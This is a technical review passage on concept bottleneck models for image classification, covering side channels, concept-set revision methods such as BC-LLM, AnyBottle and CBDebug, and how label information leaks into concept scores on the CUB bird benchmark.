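Suppose the vectors for "crest" are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the predicted probability is 0.1. The mixture is then (0.2, 0.9). If a person corrects the probability to 1, the mixture becomes (2, 0). During training, the method randomly replaces some predicted probabilities with the true values so that the label stage learns to respond to corrections.

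Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report accuracy similar to or better than that of networks without concepts. But both vectors come from the image, so another bird with a crest probability of 1 might produce (1, 3) instead of (2, 0). The label stage can distinguish the two birds even though a person sees the same score for both. Consistent with this, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues could not reconstruct these models' predictions from the concept scores alone (*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, 2026).

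### Adding concepts later or labeling them by machine

A post-hoc CBM adds concepts to a trained network. It freezes the network and fits a direction in its activations to examples of each concept. This requires fewer labels than training a concept stage, but it can only find concepts that the network already represents, which can make concept predictions less accurate. The probes on Koh and colleagues' ordinary bird network had almost three times the concept error of the CBMs.

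A label-free CBM needs no human concept labels. A language model suggests concepts based on the class names. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, then scores how well each image fits each concept. Builders can use these scores directly or train a concept stage to predict them.

Both designs often use a linear concept stage and a linear label stage. If $h$ is the vector of network features, then $\hat c=W_ch$ and the label scores are

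$$W_f\hat c=(W_fW_c)\,h,$$

which is a single linear function of the features. With enough concepts, the label stage can largely undo the concept stage. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, demonstrated this on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, where a linear CBM was more than 85% accurate with random strings of letters as its concepts. Similarly, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a label-free CBM stayed almost as accurate after the experimenters shuffled its concept labels, while a hard CBM fell to about chance.

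Adding a nonlinear layer to the concept stage made the choice of concepts matter more. With irrelevant concepts, accuracy on ImageNet100 fell by about 25 points, which would still leave it near 60%, compared with 1% for random guessing.

Machine labels can lower the quality of a CBM's concepts without lowering its prediction accuracy. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) compares CBMs on CUB that score concepts in different ways. A model with a concept stage trained on human labels identified 77.5% of the birds, and one that used CLIP's scores and the same method of selecting a few concepts per image identified 76.4%. But human annotators had marked 54% of the first model's active concepts as present, and only 18% of the second's. The most accurate model also used CLIP's scores. It identified 83.2% of the birds, but annotators had marked only 15% of its active concepts as present.

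### Current accuracy with and without the bottleneck

The fairest way to measure how much accuracy a CBM gives up is to compare it with an unconstrained model built on the same pretrained network. Kalampalikis and colleagues make this comparison for the birds, faces and clothing in the table below, and Tapli and colleagues make it for ImageNet100 and for Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. SigLIP and SAIL are vision-language models.

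| Task and network | Concept labels | Concept scores | Without concepts | CBM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | Human | Soft | 74.91% | 73.76% | −1.15 |
| Bird species (CUB) | Human | Hard, autoregressive | 74.91% | 66.98% | −7.93 |
| Smiling (CelebA faces) | Human | Soft | 78.47% | 79.28% | +0.81 |
| Clothing, incomplete concepts | Category-based | Soft | 92.68% | 91.19% | −1.49 |
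| Clothing, incomplete concepts | Category-based | Hard, autoregressive | 92.68% | 52.25% | −40.43 |
| ImageNet100, ResNet-50 | SigLIP | Soft | 91.30% | 90.12% | −1.18 |
| ImageNet100, Perception Encoder | SigLIP | Soft | 96.56% | 96.14% | −0.42 |
| Places365, ResNet-50 | SAIL | Soft | 47.33% | 35.44% | −11.89 |

With soft scores, CBMs lose about a point of accuracy on most of these tasks, but that figure can mislead. In the clothing task, the eight concepts are broad categories such as "tops", which can't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover. A linear classifier given the true concepts reaches only 60%, so a CBM that reaches 91% must be using information beyond those concepts. When Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced the CBM's scores with the true concepts, its accuracy fell to about 60%.

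On CUB, the soft CBM predicted 80.9% of the concepts correctly. Always predicting "no" would do about as well, because only a fifth of the concept labels are positive. The hard autoregressive CBM predicted 94.2% of the concepts correctly but lost almost eight points of species accuracy.

Sequential training can stay nearly as accurate with far fewer concepts. A strictly sequential model in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reached 73.75% accuracy on CUB with all 112 concepts and 72.09% with 16. An auditor would have only 16 scores to check, for a loss of 1.7 percentage points.

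The ImageNet100 results depend heavily on which model supplies the concept labels. With ResNet-50, replacing SigLIP's labels with SAIL's lowers accuracy from 90.12% to 85.56%. Tapli and colleagues also trained the label stage to imitate the unconstrained classifier, which raised accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47% in a test with SAIL. They caution that nobody has checked whether the concept scores of such models contain hidden label information.

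### The cost of concept labels

Labeling 312 attributes on all 11,788 CUB photographs took about 3.7 million judgments. To keep this affordable, the dataset's creators had one crowd worker annotate each image. Assigning concepts by species is much cheaper because labeling 112 concepts for 200 species takes only 22,400 entries, but the labels then describe a typical bird of the species rather than the one in the picture. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels agree with the per-image ones only about 82% of the time.

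*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a concept bottleneck model performs with few expert labels. In its method, VH-CBM, experts label a few hundred images and a Gaussian process extends the labels to the rest. The process compares each new image's features, taken from a pretrained network, with those of the labeled images, much as a kernel machine does. The table gives F1 scores on CUB, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that are found. The maximum score is 1.

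| Model | Source of concept labels | Concept F1 | Species F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | People, all 4,800 training images | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Standard CBM | People, 340 images | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| VH-CBM, CLIP features | People, 340 images | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| VH-CBM, DINO features | People, 340 images | 0.89 | 0.88 |

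Labeling 340 images instead of 4,800 cuts the number of judgments from about 540,000 to at most 38,000. With DINO's features, the concept predictions were slightly more accurate than those of the fully labeled CBM. Part of the improvement, particularly in the species scores, comes from the stronger pretrained network, so the table doesn't show how much the labeling method contributed.

Results on other data were mixed. With CLIP's features, 340 labeled images gave a concept F1 of 0.67 on skin lesions, against 0.65 for the fully labeled CBM. The fully labeled CBM scored higher on faces (0.77 against 0.69) and on computer-generated shapes (0.99 against 0.91).

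### Sending part of the prediction around the concepts

When the concepts leave out something the task needs, a side channel can supply it by giving the label stage extra numbers $z$, computed directly from the input, so that $\hat y=f(\hat c,z)$. In Kalampalikis and colleagues' tests on CUB, adding a side channel to a standard CBM increased training time by 2% and raised accuracy from 73.76% to 74.36%, which is about half a point below the unconstrained network.

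The side channel makes interventions harder to interpret. If a person sets "crest" to 0 on a photograph of a cardinal, $z$ may still contain evidence of the crest. Gao and colleagues count such models as interpretable by design, but say they trade some fidelity for capability.

In October 2025, Debot and Marra, in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, proposed a way to measure this trade. They run a model twice on each test input, once normally and once with $z$ replaced by a value that doesn't depend on the input. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the two predictions agree:

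$$\mathrm{SIS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\bigl[\hat y(x_i)=\hat y_{\text{concepts only}}(x_i)\bigr].$$

A score of 1 means that disabling the side channel never changes a prediction. For yes-or-no labels, a fairly high score can arise by chance. Two unrelated predictors that each answer "yes" 80% of the time agree on 68% of inputs. A reliable estimate of the score needs a large test set. Debot and Marra give a margin of error of 2 points for 1,000 examples, but the formula they cite gives about 4.3 points.

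They trained five kinds of side-channel model, including concept embedding models, which they treat as having a side channel because the vectors have no names. They varied how much the models relied on $z$ by changing the strength of a penalty for disagreement between the two predictions. On CelebA, where the concepts don't contain everything the labels depend on, accuracy rose as the models relied more on the side channel. Models trained only for accuracy relied on it heavily.

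A model can rely slightly less on the side channel with little loss of accuracy. On CelebA, the most accurate linear model trained without the penalty scored 84.94%, and many of its largest weights were on unnamed numbers. The most accurate one trained with the penalty scored 84.75%, and its largest weights were on concepts such as gray hair, which it used to predict whether a person was young. Models trained with the penalty also responded more to interventions.

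A side channel can also make up for a label stage that is too simple. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concept scores can separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. If the side channel computes "first but not second" and "second but not first", adding those two numbers gives the right answer. The side channel adds no information beyond the concepts, but the visible weights no longer explain the prediction.

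Debot and Marra found this pattern in a task where models add two handwritten digits and the concepts are the digits' identities. When the label stage was linear, accurate models depended completely on the side channel, and models that didn't depend on it were very inaccurate. When the label stage was a neural network, a model could be accurate without the side channel but still used it unless the penalty discouraged this.

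Kalampalikis and colleagues control reliance on the side channel differently by switching the whole channel off at random during training. Their model, CREAM, also restricts which concepts can affect which labels. On the clothing task, CREAM's accuracy was 57.10% without a side channel and 92.43% with one. The side channel was nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify, but varied for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts don't identify. Accuracy stayed close to that of the unconstrained network even when the side channel was switched off almost all the time during training.

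## Can the set of concepts be revised between fits?

A standard CBM keeps the concepts its builders chose at the start. If they left out the crest, refitting the label stage won't add it. A side channel makes the model less interpretable, as Debot and Marra showed, and it may not recover the lost accuracy. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests models on a robot classification task whose concept list omits a relevant feature, foot shape. None of the three models with side channels outperformed an ordinary network, even after perfect corrections to the listed concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, found that correcting a concept is more likely to make the prediction worse when the concept set is incomplete.

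Several methods revise the list of concepts instead. They fit a model, look for what it misses or misuses, change the concepts and refit. An RFM also alternates between fitting and updating, but it computes the update with a formula. The AGOP can give every input a slope because the inputs already exist. An unlisted concept has no score and therefore no slope, so a language model, a word bank or another network has to propose it.

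### A language model inside a statistical search

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, keep a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a doctor's note mentions smoking. Their method, BC-LLM, starts by having a language model write short phrases describing each training example. The most predictive phrases suggest the first list of questions. Each round then replaces at most one question:

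1. Drop one question and hold back a random half of the training data.
2. On the other half, find the phrases that add most to the remaining questions as predictors of the label.
3. Show those phrases to the language model and ask for about ten replacement questions.
4. Have the language model answer the new questions for every example.
5. Choose one candidate, favoring those that predict the held-back labels well, and accept or reject it.

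With a single candidate, the probability of accepting it is

$$\alpha=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y_{\text{held}}\mid y_{\text{seen}},\ \text{new list})}{p(y_{\text{held}}\mid y_{\text{seen}},\ \text{old list})}\right\}.$$

If the held-back labels are half as probable under the new list as under the old one, the method accepts the new question half the time. Occasionally accepting a worse question helps the search leave a poor list. The method holds back only some of the labels because a language model given none would mostly propose irrelevant questions, while giving it all of them would leave no fresh data for testing its proposals.

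The search passes through the whole list five times, so a list of five questions takes 25 rounds and considers up to 250 candidates. The finished model averages the predictions of the last 20 lists, so an auditor looks at how often each concept appears in them instead of reading one fixed list. In a model of hospital readmission, for example, a history of drug use appeared in 76% of the lists and hypertension in 47%.

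Feng and colleagues tested BC-LLM on 37 tasks, each involving telling apart the bird species in one family. They didn't tell the language model that the labels were species. The table gives average accuracy with two language models.

| Source of concepts | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, proposed once | 64.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model, added after errors | 53.8% | 64.0% |
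| BC-LLM | 68.0% | 66.5% |
| Human annotators | 65.8% | – |
| No concepts (ResNet-50) | 66.4% | – |

The 95% interval for BC-LLM with GPT-4o mini runs from 61% to 75%, so its lead over the human concepts and the ordinary network is uncertain. BC-LLM's advantage over adding concepts after errors depends heavily on which language model it uses.

In one test, the experimenters generated labels from five facts in clinical notes, such as whether the patient smoked or was retired. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model given the correct five questions. They also used BC-LLM to add four concepts from clinical notes to a hospital's existing readmission model. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a readmitted patient above one who wasn't readmitted, rose from 0.60 to 0.64. The test set had only 500 patients, and the interval for the new AUC runs from 0.58 to 0.70.

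Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, the search converges on the lists that predict best, even if the language model's proposals are poor. The theorem concerns only prediction, so if a shortcut predicts best in the data, the search will converge on it.

*S²COPE* (2026) improves the vision-language model that proposes the concepts. The model starts with generic labels and learns to name more specific visible details over successive rounds of training.

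### Adding concepts to explain what remains

Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the model find a gap before anyone names it. Their method, Res-CBM, starts with a bank of words and uses CLIP to score how well each word fits an image. It then adds a few unnamed vectors:

$$\hat y=A\,Wf+B\,Uf.$$

Here $f$ is the image's features, the rows of $W$ are the vectors for the named words, and the rows of $U$ are the unnamed vectors. The matrices $A$ and $B$ turn the two sets of scores into predictions. The loop has four steps:

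1. Fit $A$ to predict the labels from the named words alone.
2. Hold $A$ fixed and train $U$ and $B$ to reduce the remaining error.
3. Remove one unnamed vector and add a new vector to the named set. Train it to predict the labels while staying close to a few words from a larger bank.
4. Repeat step 3 until no unnamed vectors remain.

The method has no test for rejecting a new concept. The number of rounds equals the number of unnamed vectors, which was 10 for CIFAR-10 and 15 for CIFAR-100. On six image datasets, average accuracy rose from 58% with the initial words to 70% after the loop. A CBM with human concept labels averaged 67%, and an unconstrained linear classifier on the same features averaged 77%. On the CUB birds, accuracy rose only from 59.9% to 62.4%, below the 65.1% of the CBM with human labels. Shang and colleagues suggest that common words are poorly suited to expressing fine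 differences between species.

The training in step 3 pulls a new vector towards existing words without forcing it to equal one, so its name may be only approximate. For example, the loop added "nectar", which helped separate honeybees from dragonflies. Nectar is rarely visible in a photograph, so the vector may respond to flowers instead. If so, a photograph of a honeybee on a wall would lack the "nectar" signal that the model uses to recognise honeybees.

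### Drawing concepts from a network's own features

A bank of words can also lack a concept the task needs. Another source of concepts is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable thing.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, select from such a list by comparing a small concept model with an unconstrained "teacher" that uses the same frozen image features. Each round works as follows:

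1. Fit the current concepts to the teacher's outputs by least squares and compute the residual, the part they fail to explain.
2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find the regions that matter to the teacher but not to the concept model.
3. Shortlist the features that are active in those regions.
4. Add the feature that best matches the residual, and refit the concept model.

The score for feature $j$ is

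$$s_j=\frac{\lVert c_j^{\top}R\rVert}{\lVert c_j\rVert},$$

where $c_j$ lists the feature's activation on every image and $R$ is the residual. Suppose the residuals on four images are 2, 2, −2 and −2. A feature with activation 1 on the first two images and 0 on the others scores $4/\sqrt2=2.83$. One that is active only on the first image scores 2, and one that is equally active on all four scores 0.

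The loop stops when the concept model comes close enough to the teacher's validation accuracy, when progress stalls, or when no candidate is good enough. It then returns the concept set with the best validation accuracy. Each round usually adds one feature, so the number of rounds is roughly the number of concepts. The table compares the full method with random selection, showing how far each differs from the teacher's test accuracy in percentage points.

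| Task | Concepts, full method | Difference | Concepts, random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| 15 kinds of machine | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| 7 skin lesions | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

On five of the six tasks, random features came within a point of the selected ones, so matching the teacher's accuracy is weak evidence that the loop found the right concepts. Selection mainly gives an auditor fewer concepts to check, though the images that most strongly activate each selected feature are also more alike on average. The loop also reproduces the teacher's faults, because a shortcut that the teacher uses shows up in the residual like any other missing feature.

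De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, revise the concept set only once. Their method, M-CBM, starts from a finished image classifier:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations, and discard features that rarely fire and barely affect its predictions.
2. Show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate a feature and ten that don't, and ask for a name.
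3. Merge near-identical names, then have GPT-4.1 mark each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images.
4. Train a new concept stage on those marks, followed by a sparse linear label stage.

Step 3 is necessary because a name is only a guess about what a feature detects. The final concept score comes from a detector trained on the name, not from the original feature.

To compare methods fairly, De Santis and colleagues limit each model so that, on average, five concepts supply 95% of the total contribution to a class's score. Under this limit, the revised model, M-CBM, was three points below the original classifier on CUB (73.7% against 76.7%) and four points below it on ImageNet (72.2% against 76.2%). A label-free CBM reached 58.1% on CUB and 62.2% on ImageNet. M-CBM's concept lists are long, though, with 278 concepts for CUB and 2,648 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

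### Removing concepts a person distrusts

A model may also use a concept that it should ignore, such as "beach" when it classifies birds. Deleting the concept doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because other concepts can carry the same information. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, add steps that make the background less useful during retraining. Their method, CBDebug, runs once:

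1. A person marks the concepts to remove.
2. The old concept stage scores every training image for those concepts.
3. The method gives more weight to images in which the unwanted concepts and the label don't go together as usual.
4. It alters some of the low-weight images by mixing in pictures of unwanted concepts, and retrains the model.

To find the weights, CBDebug shuffles the labels and trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of label and concept scores from shuffled ones. If $\eta$ is the probability that a pair is shuffled, its weight is $\eta/(1-\eta)$. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, and 95% of each type appear on their usual background. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real data but 25% of the shuffled data, so their ideal weight is 25/47.5, or 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data, so their ideal weight is 10.

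Six people marked concepts for models trained on Waterbirds, a dataset where bird type correlates with background. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. PIP-Net uses image patches as concepts, and the post-hoc CBM uses words.

| Model | Original | Concepts removed | Ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
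| Post-hoc CBM | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |

The original post-hoc CBM relied on the background concepts "beach", "harbor" and "forest". After ordinary retraining, it relied on other background concepts, "water" and "bamboo". After CBDebug, its top concepts all described birds. Like the ordinarily retrained CBM, an RFM can switch to a correlated column when one is removed.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. For the post-hoc CBM, the standard deviation across the six sessions was 16 points. The method also doesn't test whether a removal is justified, so the result depends on the person's judgment. Enouen and Galhotra also let a language model choose the concepts to remove. On the CelebA faces, accuracy for the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%, so a rule that accepted only changes that raise average accuracy would have rejected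 this change.

### Comparing these loops with an RFM

| Method | Change in one round | Rule for keeping the change | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | Recomputes all of $M$ | Validation error picks the best round | Usually up to 10 |
| BC-LLM | Replaces one concept | Probability of held-back labels | 5 per concept |
| Res-CBM | Turns one unnamed vector into a concept | None | 10 or 15 |
| AnyBottle | Adds one feature | Fit to the residual, then validation accuracy | About 1 per concept |
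| M-CBM | Builds a new concept set | Effect on the original classifier's predictions | 1 |
| CBDebug | Removes all distrusted concepts | Human judgment | 1 |

An RFM's update needs only matrix arithmetic, while each step of a search may take far more computation. For the readmission model, running BC-LLM with four concepts and five passes over 1,000 patients requires about 20,000 queries to a language model.

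Concepts that a method selects for accuracy may simply encode the label. De Santis and colleagues tested this by replacing M-CBM's concept names with random words before GPT-4.1 annotated the images. On CUB, the real names gave higher accuracy than the random words when predictions used three to five concepts, but the two did about equally well with ten or more. Limiting the number of concepts per prediction therefore makes accuracy more informative, though the random words still performed far above chance.

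How well a name matches its score depends partly on whether the name or the score comes first. BC-LLM writes a question and then has a language model answer it, so the question defines the score and the main risk is a wrong answer. AnyBottle chooses a feature first and names it afterwards, so the name may be wrong. M-CBM trains new detectors for its names using GPT-4.1's annotations, so the detectors inherit its mistakes. On CUB, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels 69.5% of the time when it annotated 25 images at once and 74.0% when it annotated them one at a time. The human labels are noisy too, so these figures understate its accuracy. Annotating ImageNet one image at a time would raise the cost from $370 to $9,250.

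Human corrections can make a model less accurate when its concept set is poor. In *Measuring What Matters*, correcting concepts improved most models' accuracy when the concept list was the true one or came from a discovery process, but could reduce it when an automated method had generated the list.

Repeated selection can also overfit. Res-CBM uses the same training images to find a gap and to choose the concept that fills it. BC-LLM draws a new random split in every round, which protects each decision from overfitting, but over 25 rounds almost every example is used both to propose concepts and to judge them. AnyBottle may compare hundreds of concept sets on the same validation images. On the skin lesions, its results relative to the teacher differed between validation and test data, which Stammer and colleagues took as a sign that the loop had fitted noise in the validation images. To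 measure the revised model's accuracy, an auditor needs examples that were not used to choose its concepts.

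## Do the named concepts really carry the prediction?

Each concept score in a concept bottleneck model is a number, so it can hold more than the answer to one yes-or-no question. The named concepts therefore may not fully account for a prediction, even when the model has no side channel and they appear to. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) described this leakage of label information a year after Koh and colleagues revived the design, and researchers still disagree about how much harm it does.

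### How a score can carry the label

Suppose a model must distinguish northern cardinals from summer tanagers, the two species are equally common, and the only concept is "red body". Every bird in the photographs has a red body, so the true concept is always 1 and can't support more than 50% accuracy. But joint training might produce a score of 0.95 for cardinals and 0.85 for tanagers. Both scores round to 1, so the concept predictions look perfect. If the label stage computes 20 × (score − 0.9) and predicts "cardinal" when the result is positive, it also classifies every bird correctly.

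Training would favor this because it can lower the joint loss. Compared with a score of 0.95 for every bird, lowering the tanagers' score to 0.85 raises the average concept loss by 0.06 but reduces the label loss from 0.69 to 0.31. The joint loss therefore falls unless the weight $\lambda$ on the concept loss is above about 7.

The example also shows that correcting a concept score can turn a right prediction into a wrong one. For a tanager, the label stage computes 20 × (0.85 − 0.9) = −1, which gives the right label. If a person sees the red body and sets the score to 1, the result becomes 2 and the model predicts "cardinal".

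Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as the accuracy a model has in excess of the best predictor that uses the true concepts:

$$\Lambda=\max\bigl(A_{\text{model}}-A_{\text{true concepts}},\,0\bigr).$$

In the example, $\Lambda$ is 50 percentage points. In the clothing task described earlier, the CBM reached 91% and a linear classifier given the true concepts reached 60%, so $\Lambda$ is about 31 points.

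Other measures use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish leakage about the label from leakage between concepts. With $C_i$ for a true concept, $\hat C_i$ for its predicted version and $Y$ for the label, the two kinds occur when

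$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j).$$

In the example, the true concept carries 0 bits about the species and the score carries 1 bit.

A low leakage score doesn't establish that a model predicts from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* reports label leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM), 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based CBM. The energy-based model scored low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

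### An audit of the bird benchmark

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues examined where the accuracy of these models comes from on CUB, the bird dataset used in most CBM research. To measure how well the true concepts identify the species, they first gave several kinds of classifier the 112 concepts that annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. A joint CBM trained on the same per-image labels reached 58.2%, and a concept embedding model reached 67.5%. With species-level labels, which give every photograph of a species the same concepts, the two models reached 72.6% and 76.9%.

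The 37.5% figure is a reference point, not an upper limit, because the per-image labels are noisy and record only that a wing is red, while an image model can detect how red it is. Still, these limitations would have to be very large to explain the whole difference.

Species-level labels hide the problem because each species has its own profile of concepts, so the true profile identifies the species perfectly and $\Lambda$ is zero for any model. A network can then predict every concept correctly by recognizing the species and looking up its profile. The species-level labels match the per-image labels only about 82% of the time, so a model that predicted only the concepts visible in each image would score about 82% against the species-level labels. The joint CBM and the embedding model both scored about 95%, so they were predicting concepts typical of the species even where the photograph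 didn't show them.

Saralajew and colleagues next tested whether the concept scores are enough to reproduce each model's predictions. They fitted a linear probe that predicts the species from those scores alone.

| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on the scores | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | Species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 |
| Concept embedding model | Per image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 |
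| Joint CBM | Species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 |
| Joint CBM | Per image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 |

A probe on the embedding model's internal vectors reached 75.0% with species-level labels and 68.6% with per-image labels, close to the model's own accuracy. The missing information is therefore in the vectors, which a person reading the scores doesn't see. The joint CBM's gap is harder to interpret because part of it may come from a difference in training. The model trained its label stage together with the rest of the network, whereas the probe was fitted afterwards.

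A small gap doesn't rule out leakage, because the scores can contain more information about the species than the concepts do. With per-image labels, the probe reached 57.2% accuracy using the joint CBM's scores, about 20 points more than with the true concepts. Rounding the scores to yes or no, as hard CBMs do, lowered this to 52.1%. With species-level labels, rounding made almost no difference (69.0% against 68.5%), since 112 yes-or-no answers are more than enough to encode 200 species.

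### Keeping the label out of concept training

Saralajew and colleagues trained several versions of one model to find out how species information gets into the concept scores. Each version scores a concept by its strongest match at any location in the image. After training, a linear probe predicts the species from the frozen scores alone.

One design choice they varied was how much of the image each feature can use. A ResNet50 feature can use the whole image. BagNet is a related network in which each feature depends on one small square patch, here 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide.

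| Network | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, whole image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Concepts and label | 70.6% | 55.0% |

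Restricting the features to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. The remaining species accuracy, 42.8%, is close to what the true per-image concepts support. Smaller patches damaged the concepts themselves, because a shape or a wing pattern doesn't fit into a nine-pixel patch. Changing the network may alter more than patch size, so the comparison doesn't exactly isolate the effect of locality.

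Also training on the species label raised species accuracy from 42.8% to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, below the roughly 80% that always answering "no" would get. The concept scores still held some information, since they ranked present concepts above absent ones 72% of the time, down from 83%. Gradients from the label had partly turned the concept detectors into species detectors.

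This is direct evidence for separating the stages, because keeping the label out of concept training protected the concepts, at least in this model. But the ResNet50 in the first row never trained on the label either, and its scores still identified 72.1% of the birds, because the species-level concept labels gave it information about the species. Sequential training removes the label from the loss function, but a model can still learn about the label from any concept labels derived from it.

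Species information can also enter through the overall size of the scores. A standard CBM computes each score by multiplying a concept's weight vector with a shared feature vector, so scaling up the feature vector pushes many scores to their extremes at once. In a separate test on CUB, removing the lengths of both vectors left concept accuracy almost unchanged (82.8% against 81.6%) but cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

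### Whether scores respond to the right body part

A score can be correct and still rest on the wrong evidence, as with the lipstick classifier that relied on the eyes. The patch-based model makes this easy to check, because each score comes from one known patch. Saralajew and colleagues compared each patch's location with annotators' marks on the birds' body parts. The table gives the share of concepts whose patch was centered within about 34 pixels of the correct part.

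| Body part | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model mostly used the head, even to predict concepts about the wings or tail. The head is very distinctive, and once the model recognizes the species, it can infer every other concept. Per-image labels weakened this shortcut, because two birds of the same species no longer had to have the same concept labels. Tails and legs remained a problem, perhaps because they are small.

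The audit also included a test that works for any model, in which the experimenters blurred the body part that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the patch-based model, where scores run from −1 to 1, the average drop was 0.437, which was 0.355 more than for blurring a random area. In the concept embedding model, where scores run from 0 to 1, the average drop was 0.034, only 0.017 more than for a random area. Blurring the part changed the embedding model's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, even though the concept scores barely changed on average.

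A score can stay steady for an innocent reason. A birdwatcher who recognizes a cardinal by its head can report the color of its hidden tail, and species-level labels train a model to do the same. The answer may be right, but it describes the species rather than the particular photograph. Such a score would be useless to a radiologist who wants to know whether this patient's X-ray shows a bone spur.

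The patch-based model's large average drop also needs careful interpretation, because blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test interventions, and all their results come from one dataset with unusually noisy labels.

### The case that there was never a bottleneck

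Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each score to contain its concept and places no limit on what else it contains. A representation from which one could reconstruct the entire photograph would satisfy it. A true bottleneck would also require

$$I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)=0,$$

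where $Z_j$ is the score before its conversion to a probability and $X$ is the input. Once someone knows whether the concept is present, the score should reveal nothing more about the image.

Their remedy, the minimal CBM, adds random noise to the scores and penalizes the squared distance between each score and a fixed target of 3 for "present" or −3 for "absent". The cardinal and tanager scores of 0.95 and 0.85 correspond to 2.9 and 1.7 on this scale. With noise of standard deviation 1, even the best label stage could tell the two species apart only 73% of the time, and the penalty would pull the scores even closer together.

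To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known properties of the images from the concept list. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about these properties the scores removed, beyond what the listed concepts explained. In MPI3D, a set of pictures of simple objects, the task was to name the object's shape, and the withheld property was its position along a horizontal axis.

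| Model | MPI3D, withheld information | MPI3D accuracy | CUB, withheld information | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Standard CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
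| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the listed concepts contain little information about shape, yet the standard CBM was still almost perfectly accurate. Removing the leaked information cut its accuracy by three quarters. The standard CBM's scores also retained some information about the object's vertical position, which is irrelevant to the task. The minimal CBM discarded this information completely at any penalty strength.

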